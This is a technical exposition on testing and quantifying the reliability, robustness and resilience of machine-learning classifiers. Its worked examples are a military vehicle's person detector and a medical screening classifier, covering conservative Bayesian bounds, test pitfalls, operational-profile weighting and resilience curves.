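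That prior is strange, because it gives a 50% chance that a finished detector misses more than half the people it should detect. An assessor who knows that the developers are competent and that their last three detectors worked well might reasonably start from a more favourable prior. But the choice of prior can then decide the result, and few assessors could justify the exact shape of a whole distribution.

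*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. The assessor states one belief, such as "I am 90% confident that p is at most 0.001", and then uses the worst prior consistent with it. For a test without failures, the worst prior puts all the favourable belief at 0.001, where a clean record is least likely among the good values. It puts all the doubt just above the limit, where a clean record is most likely among the bad values. If a is the stated confidence, t the value it refers to and b the limit, the assessor's final confidence is at least

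$$\frac{a(1-t)^n}{a(1-t)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}.$$

With a = 90%, t = 0.001 and b = 0.005, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after 187 clean encounters instead of 598. With a = 50%, the assessor needs 734. The 90% case needs fewer because the assessor already starts with 90% confidence, and the test only has to raise it to 95%. Anyone who doubts that initial 90% has good reason to doubt the conclusion.

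A single failure makes confidence in a detector much harder to justify. The most sceptical assumption is now that a good detector would almost never fail, which makes the failure strong evidence that this detector is bad. To recover any confidence, the assessor must also justify a tiny lower limit on the failure probability of any real detector. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing this limit on large comparisons, such as one in which all 16 pedestrian detectors tested made errors.

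### When the log does not record the type of failure

Records from real use often show that a system failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad study what happens when the log does not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. They prove four theorems, one for each combination of log (with or without this distinction) and floor (on the total failure probability or on the probability of each failure type). If there are no failures, all four theorems give the same confidence.

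After a failure, the number of correct classifications needed to restore confidence depends heavily on whether the log records the type of failure and on which lower bounds the assessor can justify. In one numerical example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that a driving monitor fails at most about once in 10¹⁰ classifications, and assumes that each of two types of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. The monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications and then fails once. If the log records the type of failure, the assessor needs about 10¹³ further correct classifications to return to 95% confidence. If it does not, an analysis that lumps the two types together requires about a thousand times fewer. If the log records the type but the assessor can justify a lower bound only for the total probability of failure, no number of further correct classifications will restore 95%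 confidence.

A record that lumps the types of failure together leads to more confidence than the full record, because a sceptic with the full record can suppose that a good monitor's failures are nearly always false alarms. On that assumption, one missed danger counts heavily against the monitor being good. An analysis of the lumped record looks cautious but leaves out this worst case. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the full calculation for every combination of failure types that the log allows and keeping the lowest confidence.

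The factor of a thousand comes from their extreme example, in which the claim is only slightly weaker than the target the assessor already believed in. The same formulas can be applied to a combined limit of 0.005 on misses and false stops, with the 90% belief used above and a floor of one in a million for each type. After one failure, they require about 2,300 encounters in total if the type of failure is known, and about 1,700 if the types are lumped together. That difference is still a good reason for the vehicle's log to record whether each failure was a missed person or a false stop.

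### How a test can give a false pass

All of these bounds assume that each demand is an independent draw from the right profile and that the labels are correct. Suppose a team counts 30 video frames from each encounter as separate demands. If the outcomes within an encounter have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics, the *design effect*, is

$$1 + (30-1)\times 0.5 = 15.5.$$

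Every 15.5 frames carry about as much information as one independent frame. A team that stopped after 598 clean frames would have seen only 20 encounters, equivalent to about 39 independent trials. Its real upper bound would be roughly 7.5%, fifteen times the 0.5% it claimed.

Counting encounters instead of frames solves most of this problem, but encounters can also be related if they happen on the same track on the same clear afternoon. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who has some doubt that successive outcomes are independent. As the failure-free record grew, the assessor's confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero. A very long run without failures can mean that the system is good or that it has only faced easy conditions. Spreading a test over many days and places is therefore more useful than making one trial longer.

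Labelling errors can make a detector look better or worse than it is. The detector and the person labelling the video may both miss someone lying in long grass, and the team then counts the detector's miss as a correct answer. If the labellers notice only 80% of the detector's misses, the team needs 748 clean encounters, rather than 598, to support the same claim. If the labellers instead wrongly report a miss in 0.5% of encounters, even a perfect detector has only a 5% chance of passing the 598-encounter test.

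Teams naturally recheck apparent failures, because there are few of them and each could end the project. But if they recheck only those, they correct the labelling errors that make the detector look worse and leave the ones that make it look better. A second labeller should also check a random sample of the apparent successes. The problem is severe in hospitals that follow up only the patients the classifier refers, because they never find the cases it misses.

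A test mix that differs from use can make the procedure unreliable even when every label is right. The detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 by day and 9 in 1,000 at dusk is at the looser limit when journeys are split evenly between day and dusk, so it should pass only 5% of the time. If only 5% of the test encounters take place at dusk, its failure probability in the test is 1.4 in 1,000 and it passes 43% of the time, but the reported confidence would still be 95%.

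Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe industrial projects in which teams chose representative test cases and later found that their reliability predictions held in use. They also warn that nobody could use results from one environment to predict reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software. Reweighting the results by day and dusk accounts only for the differences the team knows about.

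Retrying is the easiest of these errors to commit without noticing. Suppose a developer submits ten models, each exactly at the limit, and the team tests every one on a fresh sample. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

If one of ten models passes, its file can look perfect by leaving out the other nine, even though every individual test followed the rules. Reusing the same test set can be worse, because developers can adjust each new model to the cases the last one got wrong. The same concern applies to retesting a model after an update.

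One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% among the attempts. With ten attempts, each gets 0.5%, and the zero-failure test grows from 598 encounters to about 1,060. GS and colleagues apply this correction when they test a program under nine levels of noise and want all nine bounds to hold together. They also recommend saving effort by adding runs only when early results suggest that a system could still pass, but this requires care. If the vehicle's team plans 598 encounters but extends the test to 947 after one miss, a detector at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing overall, not 5%. Teams can extend tests safely only if they plan the possible extensions in advance and adjust the pass rule for them.

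### The feasibility limit

Even perfect sampling and labelling would not be enough for the most critical systems. Regulations for passenger aircraft require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this demand is not absurd, because it still allows about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and an aircraft has many systems that could cause one. But demonstrating this failure rate at 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours under the zero-failure rule, or 340,000 years for a single test unit.

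Another 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion. They considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Waiting for one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They say such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

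The same limit applies when developers fix faults as they appear. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total time on test was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing first reveals the faults that cause failures most often, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only more testing can show that it has not.

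These arguments apply only to extreme targets, for ordinary software as much as for learned models. If the vehicle meets ten people an hour, 598 encounters take 60 hours of driving. The stricter limit takes about 6,000 hours, which is expensive but possible, since ten vehicles could drive that in 75 eight-hour days. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. He adds that where they can, merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

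### Attempts to get round the limit

Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed, but not by enough for the most demanding targets. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that an aircraft system fails at most once in ten billion hours and wants 95% confidence that it fails at most once in a billion. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the requirement from three billion failure-free hours to about 830 million, which is still far too many to test. Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate but doesn't solve the problem. For a modest target, the reduction from 598 encounters to 187 could make a real difference to a trial's budget.

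A computer that simulates one encounter a second could finish 59,900 in under 17 hours, but the resulting bound applies only to simulated encounters. Suppose that 1 real encounter in 100 involves something the simulator does not reproduce, such as mud on the lens. The detector could fail in all of those encounters, so its real failure probability could be as high as the simulated bound plus 1 in 100. Running another ten million simulated encounters would not reduce the added 1 in 100. Simulation can support a strict limit only if the team has separate evidence that the simulator leaves out very little that matters.

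Butler and Finelli also considered running real inputs faster than they arrive in use. This doesn't help much with a flight control system that already handles ten inputs a second. But if a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. The screening classifier also receives inputs slowly in use, and a computer could process 100,000 stored scans in a few hours. However, Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct. For screening, that may take months of follow-up that faster computing cannot shorten.

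Testers can also test the hard cases more often and then correct for their true frequency. Suppose that 1 encounter in 100 is hard, perhaps because the person is lying down or half hidden, and that the detector may miss at most 5 in 100,000 encounters overall. About 3,000 clean tests would show that it misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the hard cases, which adds at most 1 miss per 100,000 encounters overall. The detector may then miss only about 4 in 100,000 easy encounters, and showing that takes about 74,000 clean tests. The total is about 77,000 tests, compared with 59,900 for simple random sampling.

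The method saves effort only if the team has another reason to believe that failures almost never occur in easy encounters. Littlewood and Strigini give grounds for caution here, because they argue that software failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not from too much of some stress that engineers can identify. Dong and colleagues mention newer techniques that use information from the model to select test cases and still produce unbiased estimates of accuracy. These techniques can make an estimate more precise, but if no failures are observed, the team still needs a bound as well as the unbiased estimate.

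The remaining option is to give each component a weaker target, which is sometimes legitimate because the system's own target is modest. Littlewood and Strigini note that a surgical robot need only be moderately dependable to improve on a human activity that often goes wrong. They also note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because they need sophisticated features to protect them from an enemy, which makes simple, conservative designs harder to choose.

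Redundancy relaxes component targets in a different way. The army allows one strike in 10,000 missions, or 5 in a million encounters, so testing the whole vehicle directly would take about 599,000 clean encounters. Testing the barriers separately takes 598 clean encounters for the detector and about 3,000 clean demands for the brake. This reduction depends on assuming that the two fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using different versions of software improves reliability to some extent. But Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at extreme levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

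Testing the brake on the detector's misses would avoid the assumption. If the detector misses 1 person in 1,000, showing that the brake works in the required 99.5% of those cases takes 598 misses without a brake failure. Collecting them on ordinary journeys would take about 598,000 encounters, almost as many as testing the whole vehicle would take. Staged misses would be far quicker to collect, but the result would depend on how closely they resemble real ones.

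## Adding robustness evidence to the reliability estimate

Statistical testing gives one result per encounter, because the detector either finds the person in time or misses them. A developer with 598 labelled images could learn more by altering each one thousands of times and checking whether the detector still gives the right answer. These checks need no new journeys and usually no new labels, because a slightly darker image of a kneeling person still shows a kneeling person. The checks measure robustness, though, and turning their results into a failure probability takes several assumptions.

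### Robustness around a single input

Researchers usually study robustness in a small region around one input. For an image, the region might contain every version in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The largest permitted change, here 0.1, is the region's radius.

One way to assess the region is to check whether it contains any image that the model labels wrongly. An attack search looks for such an image by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that most lowers the model's score for the correct label. Finding one shows that the model is not robust in that region, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust, because a better search might still succeed.

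Formal verification tries to prove that no such image exists. A simple method passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose a toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1-x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_2-x_1),$$

and reports a person if 0.3 − h₁ − h₂ is positive. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.2, so the range method concludes only that the score is at least −0.1, and the proof fails. In fact h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive, so the score never falls below 0.1. A verifier can prove this by treating x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ as separate cases. But each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, and 50 of them can produce about 10¹⁵. For large networks, verifiers often have to settle for smaller regions or unfinished proofs.

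The other way to assess the region is to estimate the probability that a random input from it gets the wrong label. This estimate distinguishes a region where one input in a billion is mislabelled from one where half are, while the yes-or-no test gives both the same result. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the probabilistic version and treats the yes-or-no version as a special case.

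Neither version gives the failure probability per demand, because a stable answer can still be wrong and some regions occur far more often in use than others. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that attack searches usually leave out the operational profile, so developers may use their resources on images that are unrealistic or almost never occur.

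Summary scores for robustness have similar problems. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe one that divides accuracy on altered inputs by accuracy on the originals. A detector with 50% accuracy on both sets scores a perfect 1, while one that drops from 99% to 90% scores only 0.91. Ben Braiek and Khomh recommend stating which changes the model must withstand and how much performance it may lose, and expect the tolerance to be much tighter for clinical decisions than for spam filters.

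Ordinary accuracy can't replace evidence of robustness. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, 2023) summarises a study of more than 500 models on three real-world datasets, one of them for cancer detection. After adjusting for training techniques, the study found very little correlation among accuracy on familiar data, robustness to natural changes and robustness to attack.

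### Weighting each region by its use

Dong and colleagues, whose team included researchers from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, developed a reliability model that uses true labels and weights each region by its use. It divides the possible inputs into cells, estimates each cell's share of use and its error rate, multiplies the two, and adds up the products:

$$p = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

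Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model gets an input from that cell wrong. With three invented cells for the person detector, the calculation is:

| Cell | Share of use | Error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in clear daylight | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Person at dusk | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Person half hidden | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0100 |
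| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 |

The unweighted mean of the error rates is 0.0703, more than five times the weighted total, because it treats half-hidden people as a third of all encounters. Even at their true share of 5%, they account for about three quarters of the failures, so the developers should probably work on that cell first.

The cells in the actual model are far smaller. Dong and colleagues demonstrate the model on a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier sorts points on a square into two classes. The procedure has four steps.

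1. The assessor finds the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, which is about 0.004 on a square with sides of length 1. Cells of about that width should each contain only one true class, and the square holds 250 × 250 = 62,500 of them.
2. To estimate each cell's share of use, the assessor places a smooth bump over every data point, adds up the bumps, and multiplies their combined height at the cell's centre by the cell's area. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation.
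3. The assessor draws random points from each cell and counts how many the classifier gets wrong. If a cell contains data points with different labels, the assessor assumes that the classifier is always wrong there.
4. The assessor adds up the products and calculates an upper bound from the uncertainty in the estimates.

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to two synthetic datasets, one with sparse data and one with dense data.

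| Dataset | Test error | Unweighted mean cell error | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

In the Siemens example, weighting raised the estimate by almost two thirds because the classifier's mistakes cluster near the middle of the square, where most of the data lie. Weighting made little difference in the sparse example, whose profile is nearly flat.

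### An estimate below the test error

The Siemens result is odd because the weighted estimate of 0.0049 is little more than a quarter of the test error of 0.018. If the test points represent real use, which is an assumption of the model, both figures estimate the same probability. Robustness can't explain such a large difference between them, though Dong and colleagues take the low cell errors as a sign that the classifier is robust and describe the weighted result as a middle point that represents reliability.

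A better explanation may be the way the method labels empty cells. Even 6,000 data points would leave at least 90% of the 62,500 cells empty, so the assessor has no true label for them. The method runs the classifier on random points in each empty cell and takes its most common answer as the true label. Suppose the true class in a cell is "person" but the classifier answers "bush" 90% of the time. The method labels the cell "bush" and records an error rate of 10% instead of 90%. If the classifier answers "bush" every time, the method records an error rate of zero even though every answer is wrong.

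Zhao and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. This assumption rules out the pockets of failure that an assessor most needs to find. The cells that have labels may not help much, because the labelled points appear to be the training data, on which the classifier was wrong only 0.05% of the time.

The results on the three datasets fit this explanation. The test error is nearly ten times the weighted estimate with sparse data, 3.7 times in the Siemens example and 1.5 times with dense data, as expected if fewer empty cells mean fewer wrong votes. Three datasets are too few to prove it, and chance may account for part of each gap. Still, an authority that saw a test error of 1.8% and a cell estimate of 0.49% should not accept the lower figure without an independent way to label the empty cells.

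Three other assumptions need checking in each application. The first is that the data represent real use. Zhao and colleagues admit that this is often false, because developers usually collect similar numbers of training images for each class. Half the images for the screening classifier might show disease, although only 1% of patients have it. Records from real use can also mislead. In his later paper on language models, Zhao notes that important groups may be sparse in these records and that the recorded feedback may be selective.

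The second is that each cell has one true label. The smallest distance between differently labelled points can only shrink as more data arrive, so a cell width that looked safe may later prove too large. In the dense dataset this distance was 0.0020, about half that in the other two datasets, and the assessor needed 250,000 cells.

The model also assumes that the estimates for all the cells are independent, which affects the upper bound more than the estimate itself. The bound at 97.5% confidence is

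$$p_U = \mathbb{E}[p] + 1.96\sqrt{\mathbb{V}[p]},$$

where 𝔼[p] is the estimate and 𝕍[p] its variance. For the Siemens example, the results list an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a bound of 0.004899. But the square root of 0.000004 is 0.002, which gives a bound of about 0.0088. The listed bound fits only if 0.000004 is already the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The other two rows show the same pattern to within rounding, so the column headed as variance probably holds standard deviations. The figures are the same in the preprint and the accepted manuscript of the journal article.

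Either way, the bound is well below the test error, so correcting the column heading would not make the bound trustworthy. It covers random variation in the estimates but not wrong votes or unrepresentative data. It also relies on independent errors cancelling across 62,500 cells. In the workshop version of the Siemens example, each bump had a width of 0.2, or fifty cells, so one data point affected the estimated shares of thousands of neighbouring cells. If every cell contributed equally and all the errors rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be √62,500 = 250 times larger. A standard deviation of 0.000004 would become 0.001, and the bound would rise to about 0.0069.

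### From points to images and an underwater vehicle

Images have too many pixels to divide into cells this way. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 × 28 pixels. Splitting each pixel's range in half would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Dong and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They compress each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, to 16.

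They estimate the operational profile in this compressed space and turn each compressed point back into an image. They then build a region around that image by allowing small pixel changes, and estimate how often the classifier errs inside it. Because the budget covers only some of the regions, they sample k of them at random and take a weighted average:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

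where wᵢ is the estimated weight of region i in use.

Errors inside a region may be too rare for simple random sampling. If one altered image in a million causes an error, an assessor would need several million samples to see a few errors. Adaptive multilevel splitting reaches these rare errors in steps. At each step, it keeps the tenth of the samples that come closest to causing an error and generates new samples at least as close. Each step covers a factor of ten, so six steps reach one in a million, using about 6,000 samples in total at 1,000 per step. Dong and colleagues report 0.43 seconds per region for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10, so 10,000 CIFAR-10 regions would take nearly 19 hours.

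For classifiers with ordinary training, the unweighted mean error across regions was higher than the test error on both datasets, the opposite of the result for the points on a square. On MNIST, the weighted estimate was much lower than the unweighted one. A few regions carried most of the weight, which made the variance unstable and the upper bound loose. The CIFAR-10 profile was flatter, and the two estimates were closer together.

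Dong and colleagues then repeated the experiment with adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it. This reduced both the weighted and unweighted estimates. Test error barely changed on MNIST, from 2.35% to 2.12%, but on CIFAR-10 it rose from 8.54% to 16.28%. A developer who looked only at the cell estimates would think the new CIFAR-10 model was more reliable, although it makes nearly twice as many mistakes on unaltered test images.

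The estimates can mislead partly because the method assumes inputs are spread evenly within each region. Nearly all the images in such a region look like the original with random static added. Uniform sampling almost never generates the organised patterns that shadows, blur and rain produce, so the estimate mainly measures sensitivity to static. The method also has no regions for conditions missing from the collected data, such as fog.

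The simulated vehicle in the underwater study surveys an area, inspects assets such as pipelines and power cables, and docks by itself. The team counts the first frame in which an object comes into view as one input. A further problem is that the reliability model covers only classification. A detector must also locate the object, report it in time and keep track of it, but Dong and colleagues leave the reliability of these functions to future work.

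### Broader cells and uncertain shares

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) keeps the weighted sum from the 2022 demonstration but replaces the tiny cells with broader groups of tasks, and applies the method to language-model agents that work together. It sorts demands by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available, and uses test results to estimate how often each agent fails in each group. It then combines the agents' results according to how the workflow connects them, and weights each group by how often it occurs in use. This avoids dividing up the pixel space, but requires labelled tests for every group.

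The method also allows for uncertainty about the profile. A log of 100 encounters might contain 70 in daylight, 25 at dusk and 5 with someone half hidden. Rather than treat these shares as exact, the assessor adds a small number of imaginary encounters, say two, and considers every way of dividing them among the groups. If both have a half-hidden person, that group's share becomes 7 in 102, and with the error rates from the table the failure probability is

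$$\frac{70 \times 0.001 + 25 \times 0.01 + 7 \times 0.2}{102} \approx 0.0169.$$

If both take place in daylight, the result is about 0.0130. The range shows how much the result depends on the assessor's prior assumptions, but it leaves out much of the chance variation in a log of 100 encounters. If 5 of 100 random encounters involve a half-hidden person, the 95% upper bound on the true share of such encounters is about 10%. At 10%, they alone would contribute 0.02 to the failure probability.

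Robustness results could also supply the prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference needs. Salako and Muhammad base such beliefs on evidence gathered before anyone observes the classifier in operation, and Zhao and colleagues present their cell estimates as a possible source. Using robustness results this way seems more reasonable than replacing the test with them, because real encounters can still correct the belief. But assessors have to justify their confidence in it. In the sparse dataset, an assessor who trusted the cell estimate would have started from a failure probability nearly ten times lower than the test result.

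### When an opponent chooses the inputs

The weighted sum also assumes that inputs arrive with the frequencies in the profile, but an opponent can change those frequencies. If soldiers learn that the detector struggles with half-hidden people and always stay half hidden, the failure probability in the table's example rises from 0.0132 to 0.2, although neither the detector nor any cell's error rate has changed.

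An opponent who can also choose the exact image does more damage. Suppose only one in a billion small alterations makes the detector miss a particular person. Random disturbances would almost never cause a failure, but an opponent who finds that alteration can use it every time. The certificate that Levy and Perl proposed in 2026 also has this weakness because it averages over random disturbances, so a detector could pass even if a deliberate search would nearly always defeat it.

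If an opponent interferes in a share q of encounters and succeeds in a share s of those, the failure probability becomes

$$p' = (1-q)\,p + q\,s.$$

A detector that normally misses 1 person in 1,000 would miss about 6 in 1,000 if opponents interfered in 1% of encounters and succeeded half the time. That is above the army's looser limit of 5 in 1,000. Past records can't give a dependable value for q, the share of encounters in which opponents interfere, because opponents will use a method more often once they know it works.

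With a worst-case guarantee, a test team does not need to know which alteration the opponent will choose. If formal verification shows that no alteration within a certain radius changes a correct answer, the result holds for both random and deliberate alterations. The team can combine such proofs with statistical testing by counting an encounter as a success only if the detector is right and the proof succeeds. If all 598 encounters in a random sample are successes, the team could claim with 95% confidence that an alteration within that radius could cause a wrong answer in fewer than 5 of every 1,000 encounters.

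In practice, many proofs may fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack search defeats the detector in 60 of the 598 encounters and verification succeeds in another 359. The opponent could then cause a failure in at least 10% and at most 40% of the sampled encounters. The remaining 179 are undecided, and only a stronger attack or a better proof can settle them.

Proofs are also hard to fit into the weighted sum. Dong and colleagues note that the region a verifier can prove safe is normally smaller than a cell, and suggest a cautious estimate based on the share of the cell that this region covers. With two inputs, a proof that reaches 90% of the cell's radius covers 0.9² = 81% of the cell. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, a proof that reaches just as far covers only 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁶, of the cell. Counting the rest as possible errors would give an error rate of almost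 exactly 1.

The greatest limitation is that small pixel changes cover only some of what an opponent can do. A radius of 0.1 includes slight changes in brightness. It excludes a bold pattern on a jacket, or a dark figure moving one pixel sideways against a bright sky, because both change some pixels by far more than 0.1. Ben Braiek and Khomh similarly distinguish slightly distorting the pixels of a face from adding sunglasses to it. Even a perfect proof of robustness to small alterations would not stop an opponent from hiding in long grass, where the detector may already fail on unaltered images.

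The army may therefore get more protection from the vehicle's separate, laser-triggered brake than from a larger proven radius. Suppose the patterned jacket defeats the detector every time, but the brake still fails only once in 1,000 demands. The vehicle can then stay within its limit as long as such jackets and ordinary misses together account for no more than 5 in 1,000 encounters. The team can check the brake's failure rate by driving the vehicle at dummies wearing the jacket.

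## Measuring resilience to disruption

A patterned jacket might defeat the person detector for an afternoon or a year, depending on how soon someone notices and how soon the developers can retrain the model. The failure probability per demand is an average, so it doesn't show how long such a failure lasts. To measure resilience, a test team tracks performance through a disruption and records how far it falls, how long it stays low and how much it recovers.

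The method comes largely from research on infrastructure resilience to earthquakes and other disasters. Engineers plot performance against time and often call the result a resilience curve. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" instead, because the vertical axis normally shows performance. Poulin and Kane (2021), in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves*, reviewed 273 publications and found that researchers had paid too little attention to what "performance" means and how to compare curves.

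### Setting up the test

The team first chooses what to measure. For the screening classifier, the hospital needs one curve for sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier refers, and another for unnecessary referrals. Suppose a new scanner produces brighter images and the classifier reacts by referring everyone. Sensitivity rises to 1, so its curve shows no harm, while healthy people fill the specialists' waiting list. *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?* (2019) plots several curves for the near-collapse of the Oroville dam in 2017, and the results depend on the timescale and on whether the dam's function is to store water or to release it.

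The team also needs a baseline, the performance to expect without the disruption. The simplest is the average from the weeks before, but it doesn't account for other changes in conditions, such as dusk, that would have made a vehicle perform worse anyway. In a planned test, the team can get a fairer baseline by running an undisturbed copy of the system under the same conditions. Dividing performance by the baseline makes systems comparable, but it hides how good they were to begin with. A classifier with a steady sensitivity of 0.60 gets a perfect score of 1, while one that drops from 0.95 to 0.90 gets about 0.95. The team should therefore also set a floor, an absolute level below which the hospital would stop relying on the classifier and have doctors read every scan.

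The team then lists the disruptions to test. For the vehicle, these might include mud on the lens, a cracked camera, a move from forest to desert, and the jacket. For each one, the team records how severe it is, how long it lasts and what help the system gets. The help matters because a frozen classifier can't repair itself. Performance returns when the mud falls off, a mechanic cleans the lens or the developers retrain the model. If the testers choose to wipe the lens after ten minutes, that choice determines the measured recovery time.

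Recording the curve is difficult because performance measured over a short period is a noisy estimate. Suppose ten patients with the disease come through the programme each day and the true sensitivity is 0.95. Even with no disruption, there is a 93% chance that measured sensitivity will be 0.80 or lower on at least one day in thirty. Using the worst day to measure the depth of a fall will therefore nearly always show a fall, even when there has been no disruption. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), which tests how people cope with faulty advice from AI, avoids this by estimating performance with a statistical model or over blocks of trials fixed in advance. Longer blocks reduce the noise but can hide short falls. In a planned test, the hospital can instead run thousands of stored scans through the disrupted classifier.

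### Two disruptions with the same score

Suppose sensitivity is 0.95 when the hospital installs a new scanner. It falls at once to 0.70 and stays there for 10 days, until staff notice. The developers then adjust the image processing, and sensitivity rises in a straight line to 0.92 over the next 20 days. If P(t) is performance at time t, P₀ the baseline, and t₀ and t₁ the start and end of the period studied, the area lost is

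$$L=\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\big(P_0-P(t)\big)\,dt = 10\times 0.25 + 20\times\frac{0.25+0.03}{2} = 5.3 \text{ sensitivity-days}.$$

Dividing this by the area under the baseline gives a normalised score:

$$R = 1-\frac{L}{P_0\,(t_1-t_0)} = 1-\frac{5.3}{0.95\times 30} = 0.814.$$

Now suppose a faulty software update cuts sensitivity to 0.42 for 10 days. The hospital then reverses the update, and sensitivity immediately returns to 0.95. The loss is 10 × 0.53 = 5.3 sensitivity-days, so the score over 30 days is again 0.814. With ten diseased patients a day, each disruption adds 53 missed cases.

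In the table, a is the time when staff notice the fall, f is the floor, and r is the time from which performance stays at or above 90% of the baseline.

| Metric | Formula | New scanner | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | P₀ − lowest P(t) | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Time to detect | a − t₀ | 10 days | 10 days |
| Time to recover | r − t₀ | 24 days | 10 days |
| Final level | P(t₁) / P₀ | 0.97 | 1.00 |
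| Time below a floor of 0.5 | Total time with P(t) < f | 0 days | 10 days |
| Area lost | L | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Normalised score | R | 0.814 | 0.814 |

Which disruption looks worse depends on the sensitivity floor. With a floor of 0.5, the update looks worse because it is the only one to breach the floor. But the hospital's target of fewer than 8 missed cases in 100 requires a sensitivity above 0.92. If that is the floor, the scanner looks worse, because it keeps sensitivity below 0.92 for practically the whole 30 days, compared with 10 days for the update. The hospital has to choose the floor before it sees the curves.

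The length of the period also affects the score. If the hospital keeps recording for 90 days and sensitivity stays at 0.92, the scanner's loss grows to 7.1 sensitivity-days, yet its score rises to 0.917 because the calculation includes many nearly normal days. The update's score rises to 0.938. A supplier could improve almost any score by choosing a longer period.

Recovery time depends on the threshold and starting point, so both should be stated. The 90% threshold in the table comes from *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, which uses it for a chess experiment with only ten trials after the change. At a 100% threshold, the classifier never recovers from the new scanner. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, measures recovery time from the lowest point of the curve instead of the start of the disruption. If the hospital measured from the end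 of the low period, the recovery time after the faulty update would be zero.

Area lost is still a useful summary because it converts directly into missed cases. It also measures the benefit of faster detection. If staff noticed the scanner problem after 5 days and the repair then took its usual course, the hospital would miss about 12 fewer cases. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) similarly notes that fast detection and efficient recovery reduce the accumulated loss. Noticing a fall in service is a separate problem, since nobody knows the true sensitivity on the day.

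### Where a fall begins and ends

The disruption in the hospital example has a known start time, but with real data an analyst often has to find the start and end on the curve, and different analysts may choose different points. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) describes classifiers trained to do this automatically by labelling each moment as normal, degraded or recovering. The data came from 457 simulations of wireless networks in which one, two or three of four transmitters failed and later came back. The best F1 scores, which account for both missed and false identifications, were 99% for normal operation, 98% for the degraded stage and 74% for recovery.

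Strzoda and colleagues then tried the same classifiers, without retraining, on 270 simulations of bad weather at an airport. The best average error was 1.7% for the area lost but 9.6% for the normalised score. Airport queues build up gradually, so the classifiers detected the start of each disruption late. Little performance had been lost by then, so the delay hardly changed the area. But it also removed a period of nearly normal performance from the calculation, which lowered the score. The same arithmetic raised the scanner's score when the hospital added 60 nearly normal days.

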